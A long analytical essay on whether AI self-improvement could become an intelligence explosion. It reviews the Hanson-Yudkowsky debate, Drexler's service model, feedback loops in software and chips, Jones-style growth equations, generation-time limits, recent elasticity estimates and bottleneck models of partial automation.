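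The economist Robin Hanson took up this idea in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first in improving the second. Lathes aid steam engines, for instance, if machinists use them to cut better cylinders, and steam engines aid lathes if the engines drive the lathes. Such cycles contribute to ordinary economic growth. When a cycle is short and the aid is strong, a group of tools may improve quickly together, but Hanson thinks these bursts usually end quickly too. By his count, no more than three in human history made a large and lasting change to the world economy's growth rate.

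Hanson then imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are exceptionally good at improving one another. It asks investors for millions of dollars. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use them only to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success would make the company worth backing, so Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that it had such a chance.

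Engelbart came closest to trying it, though he never spoke of taking over the world. He understood early that computer tools could improve one another unusually fast, and he led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse shown in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. His tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

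Hanson argues that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubts that a trip into the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asks his opponent why a small group of AI minds, or even a single one, should be able to improve itself past everybody else when UberTool could not.

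Later that month, Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart could not improve the part of the work that mattered. Suppose Engelbart thought that 20% of a writer's effort went into fighting the typewriter, when the true figure was 2%. Cutting and pasting text on a screen would then bring a 2% gain instead of the 20% he expected. The rest of the effort goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and a mouse doesn't improve that. This is much like the case of the optimising compiler run on its own code.

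He illustrated the point with a team that becomes 50% more productive, uses the improvement to gain another 10%, and then another 1%. Together, these gains make the team about 67% more productive, after which it stops improving. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, the team cannot pull ahead. The team also depends on the outside world for nearly everything it uses. If a company produces only 1% of the technical progress it relies on and becomes 50% better at producing it, its total progress increases by only half a percent. He argued that an AI would be different if it could take over more and more of the thinking that outside engineers do.

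Some readers of the debate thought he had underrated tools. Nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without a computer, so chip design gains enormously from earlier computers. This seems right, and it suggests that the size of the feedback varies a great deal from task to task. An estimate based on typing would be of little use for chip design or for training neural networks.

Engelbart's failure is stronger evidence against UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, than against Drexler's argument. UberTool's tools had to improve one another quickly, and the company had to outpace the rest of the world while keeping its discoveries to itself. Drexler's loop involves the whole field of AI research, so the thousands of small insights that Engelbart lacked can come from anyone in the field, and the loop could speed up without anyone pulling far ahead.

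### Did the explosion begin centuries ago?

If an intelligence explosion requires only tools that help to make better tools, one seems to have been under way since people first used a hammer to make another hammer. Engelbart came close to accepting this. He saw his project as one more stage in a long evolution of aids to thought, and wrote that in that sense people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

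Self-improvement already happens without strong AI, and sceptics see this as a reason to expect nothing dramatic. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam (2010), who gives the example of the chip maker Intel. Its engineers design each new processor on computers that contain earlier ones. Faster processors allow more detailed simulations, and design software takes over more of the work that hundreds of people would otherwise do on each chip. Naam calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence, in the loose sense that its people and computers together can do things no individual could. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's percentage growth in revenue, staff and servers. Naam concludes that positive feedback is common but usually comes with negative feedback that slows it down.

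Vinding adds that the newest tools have always helped to build the next ones, so machines that design machines would continue an old pattern. He doubts that a shortage of human software engineers is the main thing holding AI back. Even if it were, he argues, a sudden millionfold increase in the number of agents working on software would soon leave hardware production and energy as the bottlenecks. Removing those would require advancing the whole economy, so he thinks the question of whether intelligence can explode is really about whether the economy can. He grants that the growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, but recent trends make him doubt that it will do so again.

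This is a good objection to the slogan that better tools are enough, because Intel has had a feedback loop for decades without runaway growth. But Drexler's argument is about what happens as AI takes over all the tasks in the loop, and Intel never came close to automating them all. Faster computers did not make its engineers think faster, so the engineers' share of the time spent on each chip grows as the machines' share shrinks. Intel also kept hiring. We therefore cannot infer from its progress how a loop would behave if the number of people were fixed and their part in the work fell towards zero.

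Hanson counts three bursts in history, in which humans displaced other apes, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming. Each led to faster growth and ended a long period in which better tools had brought only steady progress. Three cases are too few to predict a fourth, but they show that a feedback loop can speed up after a long period of steady progress.

Vinding's point about hardware and energy remains strong, because it applies however good the AI becomes. Hardware and energy limit some kinds of acceleration much more than others.

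### Who joins the tools together?

A critic can accept that specialised programs could do each task in AI research and still deny that together they would amount to a researcher. Suppose one program finds an architecture that trains well but needs more memory than any existing chip provides. Somebody has to decide whether to shrink the network, change the training method or ask for a different chip. No single program has a score for this decision, and making it well requires some knowledge of all three subjects and of the project's purpose. Research is full of such decisions, and the largest is what to work on next. If making them requires general intelligence, the loop still needs strong AI to direct the research.

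Drexler anticipates this. A full range of services would include one that coordinates the others, and he writes more bluntly in a later essay that the coordination of tools "is itself a task". A collection of programs could then be general even though no single program in it is.

Calling coordination a task does not make it narrow, since running a laboratory is also a task. Drexler's second step requires that no task in the loop need universal competence, and this is most doubtful for coordination. The scientific community does show that specialists can jointly produce work that none of them could produce alone, with nobody directing the whole. But these specialists are people, who can read a colleague's complaint, notice that the experiment is pointless and change the plan. A community of programs that each did one thing would have no members able to do this.

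The hyperagents of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues offer a little evidence for Drexler's view, because they could rewrite their own procedure for deciding what to improve next and did about as well as a system that people had adapted by hand. Deciding what to improve is part of a research director's job, but people had chosen the problems the hyperagents worked on and fixed the tests beforehand.

Language models are a better answer to the objection than anything Drexler had available in 2019. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes them as general interfaces that can understand a request, choose and use tools, review results and help to train other models. A language model could at least discuss the memory problem with each of the specialists. But adding one changes the original argument that narrow parts would be enough, because one of the parts is now very broad.

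A system can be broad and still fall short of strong AI. A coordinator of AI research has to know about architectures, chips, budgets and how the other programs behave, but it does not have to write a will, diagnose a rash or plan a military campaign. How much general ability the work requires is an empirical question, and the answer probably lies somewhere between a program like Theano and a machine that matches people in every area. The solver can't do this work as long as nobody can write a score for a good research decision. People could make those decisions for it, but then they would have to stay involved.

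### Will tools turn into agents?

In this dispute, a tool is a program that returns an answer and leaves people to act on it. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that competition will push developers from tools towards agents, for two reasons. The first is that a developer who lets a program act directly saves time and wages over a rival whose program waits for a person to read and approve each answer. The second is that choosing its own actions helps a program think and learn. It will learn more from the same amount of computing if it can decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop calculating.

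Both reasons apply in research. A coding assistant that waits for a programmer to run each change it suggests may get through a few in an hour, while an agent that runs the code, reads the error message and tries again may get through hundreds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine from such agents, and its eighty iterations of self-modification would probably have been impractical if a person had had to run each step.

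Drexler replies by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. In markets and on battlefields, a faster reaction can decide the outcome, so there is strong pressure to let machines make tactical decisions despite the risk. In the 2010 crash, for example, trading programs acted too fast for anyone to intervene. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time, so people can ask a program for advice, evaluate it and decide for themselves. He therefore sees little competitive reason to give up that control. He also argues that basic AI research would need little human intervention, because its outputs are components such as algorithms, which do not affect the world until somebody builds them into a product.

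Drexler also distinguishes bounded agents from the general agents he considers unnecessary. An agent given a day and a fixed amount of computing to find a good training rule makes many choices of its own, but its job ends with the day, so it has no reason to acquire more computers next year. Agents like this can achieve much of the efficiency that Branwen describes. However, Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. A longer deadline, a memory that carries over between jobs and a looser description of the goal would each make the program a little more like a general agent. He expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, since many people want to.

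Branwen's view looks stronger than Drexler's as a forecast, and Drexler had moved towards it by 2023. But a forecast that developers will choose agents does not show that an intelligence explosion requires them. Still, if laboratories that use agents complete the loop much faster, a loop made only of tools might never happen in practice, even if it is possible.

Even if the task requires an agent, the agent does not have to be strong AI. The trading programs were agents, and they could do little besides trade. An agent that ran experiments on neural networks around the clock would need to be competent at that work, but it would not need any ability in law, medicine or poetry.

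### Three loops

Vinding treats an explosion in intelligence and an explosion in the economy as the same question, but Yudkowsky insists that they are different. In *New report*, his announcement of a technical report on the subject, he invited work on the intelligence explosion as a matter of cognitive intelligence rather than non-cognitive "technological acceleration". Faster AI research would not by itself mean faster progress in batteries or concrete. An improved AI might help with those later, but charging batteries and letting concrete set would still take time.

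The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI leads to better AI, and these show where Vinding's bottlenecks apply. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code that run on existing chips. In the chip design loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which also means building more factories and power stations.

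| Loop | What a turn has to wait for | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs on existing computers | Research tasks that need only a computer |
| Chip design | Manufacture and testing of the new chips | Engineering, with physical tests to check the designs |
| Chip production | Construction, materials and energy | Most of the work in a long industrial supply chain, much of it physical |

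AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini was a small step in the software loop, and its circuit design for Google's TPUs was a small step in chip design. In Naam's account of Intel, which also concerns chip design, people do much of the work. The loops have very different generation times. Somebody can install a better training algorithm the day after finding it. A new chip takes months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

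Hardware production and energy therefore limit the software loop much less than Vinding suggests, at least at first, because the loop can run on existing chips. It still needs computing power for experiments, so a fixed stock of chips may eventually slow it down. Vinding equates intelligence with the economy, which fits the chip production loop far better, since making many more chips requires more mining, construction and electricity.

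Each successive loop also requires AI to have a wider range of abilities. The software loop needs programs that can do AI research, plus whatever general ability it takes to coordinate them. Chip production needs skills from a large part of the economy, and a set of machines that had all of them would be close to strong AI that can also do physical work. Drexler's case that specialised systems are enough is therefore most convincing for software, where every task happens inside a computer and many results can be scored.

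## When self-improvement becomes an explosion

Specialised programs might improve AI software in a loop that contains no strong AI. But a loop can run for decades and bring only steady progress, as Intel's did. Writers disagree about what else has to happen before a loop counts as an intelligence explosion. They use at least four tests, so two people could agree on every measurement of a laboratory's progress over a year and still disagree about whether an explosion was under way.

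### Four tests

The weakest test is feedback, which requires that a technology's output help improve the technology itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers define recursive self-improvement this way, which would include almost any technology. The solver passes this test on its second turn, when the 63-point version proposes the next revision. The optimising compiler that runs on its own code also passes, but it soon stops improving, so an explosion needs more than feedback.

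Full automation of AI research is a more demanding test. Cunningham and colleagues cite Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who recently defined recursive self-improvement as a technology's full automation of its own improvement. The solver partly passes, since it revises its own code without help but cannot do AI research as a whole. The compiler shows a flaw in this test too, since nobody takes part in its rounds of self-improvement and the gains still die out. Good overlooked the same possibility, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They also distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that AI actually does, because regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing the research.

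Automation could still bring a large jump in speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A company that could train a leading model in 2025 could then use the same computers to run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands. Forethought guesses that once such copies can do all the research, the efficiency of AI software might double every month or two instead of every six months. If the pace then stayed at one doubling a month, progress would be fast but would not accelerate further.

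Progress passes the acceleration test if its growth rate keeps rising while the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" in roughly this sense, for very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better and faster AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. Suppose a series of revisions doubles the speed at which the solver finds good answers. The solver passes the test if the second doubling takes less time than the first on the same computer, and the third takes less time again.

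The strictest test for an intelligence explosion is a finite-time singularity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". People who use models with such a singularity need not believe it will literally happen, and the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field does. They typically expect the model to stop matching reality before the predicted singularity, but it might fit well over a huge range of capability until then.

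The choice of test matters when someone denies that an explosion is coming. A person who rules out an explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it may still expect progress to accelerate for years, which Forethought would call an explosion. For the solver, the acceleration test is the most informative, because it distinguishes a program whose improvements speed up later improvements from one that just runs out of improvements sooner.

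### How hard the next improvement is

Forethought illustrates the acceleration test with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power it needs. After two months, the same hardware can therefore run two AI researchers. Suppose ideas then get so much harder to find that the next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers need three months to write. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

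Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings together, however many there are, fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time, so the outcome depends on whether the work needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of more or less than two.

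An equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 makes this exact:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.6, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about one and a half times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances.

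Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow, and more people have more ideas.

Software that does research changes L. If its efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. This assumes that AI does all the research. Ord puts it into Jones's equation and gets

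dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed hardware, C is constant and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. The growth rate is kA^(p−1), which rises with A only if p is above 1. That requires λ to be greater than β, which means the growing workforce must speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it.

Another way to write the same condition uses the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β. To see why, suppose that research labour grows at a steady rate. The growth rate of technology can stay constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so A has to double λ/β times for every doubling of L. Cumulative effort then doubles as often as L does. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, which is also when p is above 1, although the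 two numbers differ everywhere else. (This is a trap for anyone comparing the literature, because Ord writes r for the exponent called p here.)

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

| | β = 0.8, so p = 0.8 and r = 0.75 | β = 0.6, so p = 1 and r = 1 | β = 0.4, so p = 1.2 and r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
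| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Sixth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Total improvement after about 93 months | About 46-fold | About 210-fold | Infinite in the model |

At p = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, while at p = 1.2 each takes about 13% less time than the last. When p = 1.2, the doubling times add up to 12/(1 − 0.871), or roughly 93 months, at which point the model breaks down.

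The accelerating case is gradual for a long time. After almost four years, when software has become 32 times as efficient, a doubling still takes six months. The slowing case is still fast by ordinary standards, since few technologies improve 46-fold in eight years. The gap between the two cases becomes enormous only near the end, and r alone doesn't determine how soon that comes. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but p would be 1.1 and the model would take about fifteen years to diverge instead of eight.

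To judge whether r could be above 1 for real AI software, Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI compared gains in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in the number of researchers working on them. Its central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It got 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle.

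Forethought raises its figure for AI software to between 1 and 4, because these estimates leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers found the past improvements while their computing power was growing, and they could have run fewer experiments on fixed hardware. Both adjustments rest on judgement, and the final range extends well to either side of 1. The estimates suggest that acceleration is possible, but they don't show that it is more likely than not.

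The corresponding historical estimate for computer hardware is about 7, though Forethought thinks it may be somewhat too high. This is well above the threshold, but Intel's progress never became explosive because better chips did not multiply its engineers in the way that L = C × A assumes. A high r leads to an explosion only once the technology supplies its own researchers.

Even then, r cannot stay high forever. It would be zero at the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do, because no amount of research would bring another doubling, so any acceleration has to end before that limit. Forethought sees no good reason to think that the limit lies just above human ability, because people are merely the first species on Earth clever enough for science.

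### Why the generation time matters

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the search for the next one. A real self-improvement loop has to complete a full cycle before a gain can feed back. Ord shows that the length of a cycle, called the generation time, determines whether a singularity is possible.

When p = 2, A becomes infinite at a definite date in the continuous model. If the gains instead arrive in steps that each add A² to the current A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. This is far faster than any exponential, but A is finite after every step. If each step takes at least a month, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so A cannot be infinite by then.

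To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many turns before then. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how this could happen. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI takes over all the work of making computers faster. Once the speed has doubled, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. All these periods add up to four years, at the end of which the speed is infinite.

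Ord derives a theorem from such cases: a loop reaches a singularity if and only if its turns take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, and no singularity occurs even if every turn multiplies A by a rapidly growing factor. If the turns shorten only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their total time is finite, and a singularity follows even if the gains shrink as 1/n. The size of the gains matters surprisingly little, since adding the same small amount at each turn is enough if the total time is finite.

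Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero, because making chips and training models both take time. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no turn can take less than a month. The first five turns go as before and take nearly four years. After that, speed doubles every month. At four years, the speed is 64 times the original instead of infinite, and it then grows about 4,000-fold a year. That growth would be extraordinary, but it would be exponential, because the doubling time no longer falls.

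Forethought had already considered whether the time needed to train new models would prevent an explosion. It argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, they could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. If every training run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Ord accepts the logic but expects training runs to stop getting shorter at some point, which seems the better forecast. Some loops are already very short, such as an agent rewriting the tools around its own language model, but they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research and soon run out of gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine was such a loop, with eight-hour turns and a model that never changed.

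In a nuclear reaction, too, how much each turn adds is separate from how long it takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new ones. At k = 1.0006, the neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut the reactor down after twenty-eight minutes. A small fraction of neutrons appear only after a delay, and the reaction needed them to keep going. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky stresses that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. Still, the example shows that defining an explosion needs care. Neutrons multiply exponentially when k is constant and above 1, so even a bomb would fail the acceleration test for as long as k stayed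 constant, although its very short generations make it an explosion in the ordinary sense.

Ord sketches how AI might progress if the generation time has a minimum. At first, AI grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As machines take over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit. Only the second period passes the acceleration test, and none passes the singularity test.

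Even without a delay in the loop, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach a singularity. In the equation dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate rises forever, but A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord finds this form plausible if each AI researcher's contribution increases slightly with the number of other researchers, though he concedes that it is a narrow case in continuous models. Once the loop has a minimum generation time, however, no faster-than-exponential growth reaches a singularity.

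The solver has a minimum generation time because it has to test every revision. If its three hundred test problems get one minute each on a single computer, a generation takes at least five hours. A cleverer version would find better answers in that minute, but testing it would take just as long. People could shorten each generation by lowering the time limit or adding computers, but they couldn't reduce it to zero, and adding computers would mean that the hardware was no longer fixed. The solver therefore cannot reach a singularity. Its progress could still accelerate if each five-hour generation brought a larger percentage gain than the one before.

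Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, because each year would then bring a decade of progress.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI research already passes the acceleration test. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

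(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is r. The other two factors replace the assumption that L = C × A. If AI did all the research and doubling efficiency doubled the workforce, the product of those two factors would be 1, and the condition would reduce to r > 1. While people still do part of the work, doubling efficiency may fall well short of doubling research effort.

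To put numbers on this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI builds this index by combining models' results on many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models with different sets of results can be compared. The differences between scores matter most, because a single score means little alone. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

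Models gain about 4.5 points for every doubling of the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For an explosion, each doubling of efficiency must therefore lead to about a doubling of research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, this gives a threshold of roughly 15% more research productivity per point. If moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the threshold.

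The estimated actual gain is 9% per point. In early 2025, studies had not established that AI made programmers faster, and one well-known experiment found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By the spring of 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have needed to rise more than ninefold. At 9%, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half, so the gains shrink with each round.

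The fourfold figure comes from employees' own judgements and is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely is. It also covers only engineers' work, and research needs computing power for experiments too. The survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from the Opus model's score. A broader survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

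Other uncertainties could put the gain above the threshold. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and AI may have become useful for research mostly towards the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. The estimate that algorithms triple in efficiency each year dates from 2024 and covers only the main phase of training, while a 2026 estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year. If research effort had still grown only threefold, r would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

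The assumption about algorithms and computing power is also open to doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. If better algorithms help only when training runs keep growing, a self-improvement loop with fixed hardware might stall despite the strong historical figures.

The calculation is therefore a good guide to what to measure, but only weak evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating by itself. It suggests that this is probably not happening yet and that the feedback appears to be strengthening, but it can't rule out acceleration in the near future. Laboratories could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Almost no figures currently exist for spending on those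 systems.

Even a reliable figure above the threshold would not show how far the acceleration would go. Some parts of AI software have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity at a finite date if the pattern continued.

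Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the number of people one patient infects. It compares how much an improvement in AI adds to later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In Jones's equation, with AI doing all the research, the reproduction number is r. The length of the cycle again limits the speed. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small lead cannot double in less than about ten months, however much a laboratory spends.

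Burtsev's threshold is not tied to a particular level of capability, so an explosion might not have to wait for strong AI. In one of his simulations, the reproduction number rises slightly above the threshold of 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches the level he labels artificial general intelligence. That short period helps AI reach the level in about 13 years, instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. In another simulation, the feedback is too weak ever to cross the threshold, and it saves fewer than three years. Nobody has measured most of the settings in these simulations, so Burtsev chose them to cover a range of possibilities, and the dates are not forecasts. The simulations do show that the crossing might be hard to notice, because progress just above the threshold looks like ordinary fast progress, and a laboratory with enough money and staff can make fast progress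 below it.

Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. In a simulation of three groups that freely share their improvements, each group's own reproduction number is below 1, but an advance by one raises the productivity of the others, and some of the benefit returns to the first. Similarly, the solver's revisions of its own code might bring smaller and smaller gains while its better training rules and chip layouts help other programs, whose results people then use to improve the solver. To find out whether such a loop is accelerating, people would have to measure all of it, including the steps they still do themselves.

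## What happens when some research still needs people

The simplest equations for a self-improvement loop assume that AI does all the research. No AI system does that yet, and the solver may never do it, because it can't make a research decision that nobody knows how to score. Whether the loop can still run away depends on how much the human work slows the rest.

### The bottleneck effect

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 hours, and software takes over the tasks that filled 90 of them. Even if the software does its part instantly, the project still takes ten hours, which makes it ten times as fast. Better software will not make it any faster until somebody automates part of the remaining ten hours.

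Economists call a similar pattern in whole economies the Baumol effect. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), arguing that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however well machines do everything else.

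In Aghion and colleagues' model, machines do the automated tasks and people do the others. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. It measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, no input can replace another, so a hundred extra training runs are worthless if nobody looks at the results. Above 1, machines could do so much of the automated work that the human tasks would no longer limit output. Aghion and colleagues assume a value between 0 and 1, which they call "weak link" production.

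When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, which get more attention. But the same stock of machines now has to cover more tasks, so each automated task gets less machine time. Automating a task therefore raises output only if machines can put more work into each task than people can.

Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Automation approaches 100% without reaching it, yet output grows only at a steady exponential rate. People end up doing a tiny share of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks remain essential and expensive. Tasks that still need people can also prevent explosive growth when machines automate the production of ideas, depending on how quickly the human share shrinks.

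### Two ways for AI to improve

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of this kind for AI research. It drops the usual assumption that research labour is a single quantity. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to AI, because a million copies of a program that cannot do a task still cannot do it.

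AI can improve research in two ways. It can increase its task share, α, the fraction of AI research tasks that it can do at all. It can also become more efficient, doing more useful work per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Tadepalli calls the task share "capability" and counts better work on an old task as efficiency, so a coding assistant that writes cleaner code with the same computing power has become more efficient. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run the automated researchers stay fixed.

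However much automated labour there is, research output cannot rise above a ceiling. Compared with what the people would produce alone, the ceiling is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When AI takes over a share α of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − α, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human labour. If σ is 0, output can rise by up to that factor. If σ is higher, plentiful automated work partly makes up for scarce human work, and the exponent raises the limit on output.

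With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2 times human-only output at σ = 0 and about 5.9 times at σ = 0.61. With 90% automated, the ceilings are 10 times and about 366 times. Which ceiling applies to research is uncertain, because nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli therefore takes the central value, 0.61, from Epoch AI's model of the wider economy.

Reaching the ceiling would take unlimited automated labour. With a finite amount, X, and human labour L, research output is

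R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as there is enough automated labour to make it worth using on every task it can do. Both kinds of labour are in units of one human researcher. At σ = 0.61, with human-only output set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Automated labour compared with human labour | Half of tasks automated | 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
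| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If half the tasks are automated, increasing automated labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff raises output by only about a third. The tasks that still need people limit output, and greater efficiency does little to change that.

Automating a larger share of tasks is not enough by itself either. If automated labour is 10 times the human staff, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from half to 90% raises output from 4.3 to 11. Output cannot go higher, even if AI can do 99.9% of the tasks, because there are only 11 units of labour in total. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because, when the number of chips is fixed, only these gains add automated researchers.

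This gives two conditions where the fully automated loop had one. In that loop, progress accelerates if returns to research, r, are above 1. Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and for the task share:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. When technology advances by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ%. Efficiency returns (r_E) are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, and task-share returns (r_C) are the number of times the ceiling doubles. An explosion requires both to be above 1, because in the long run the lower one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r_C were 3 and r_E were 0.8, progress would eventually slow just as it would in a fully automated loop with r = 0.8.

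When both are above 1, the model also reaches a finite-time singularity. Like the simpler equations, it has no generation time, so the singularity should not be taken literally.

### An explosion without full automation

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research that only humans can do falls towards zero as technology advances but never reaches it, and an intelligence explosion can still happen. Forethought's analysis started from AI systems that had already taken over all of AI development. Tadepalli's result suggests that an explosion does not require full automation, and that how fast research is automated matters more than whether all of it is.

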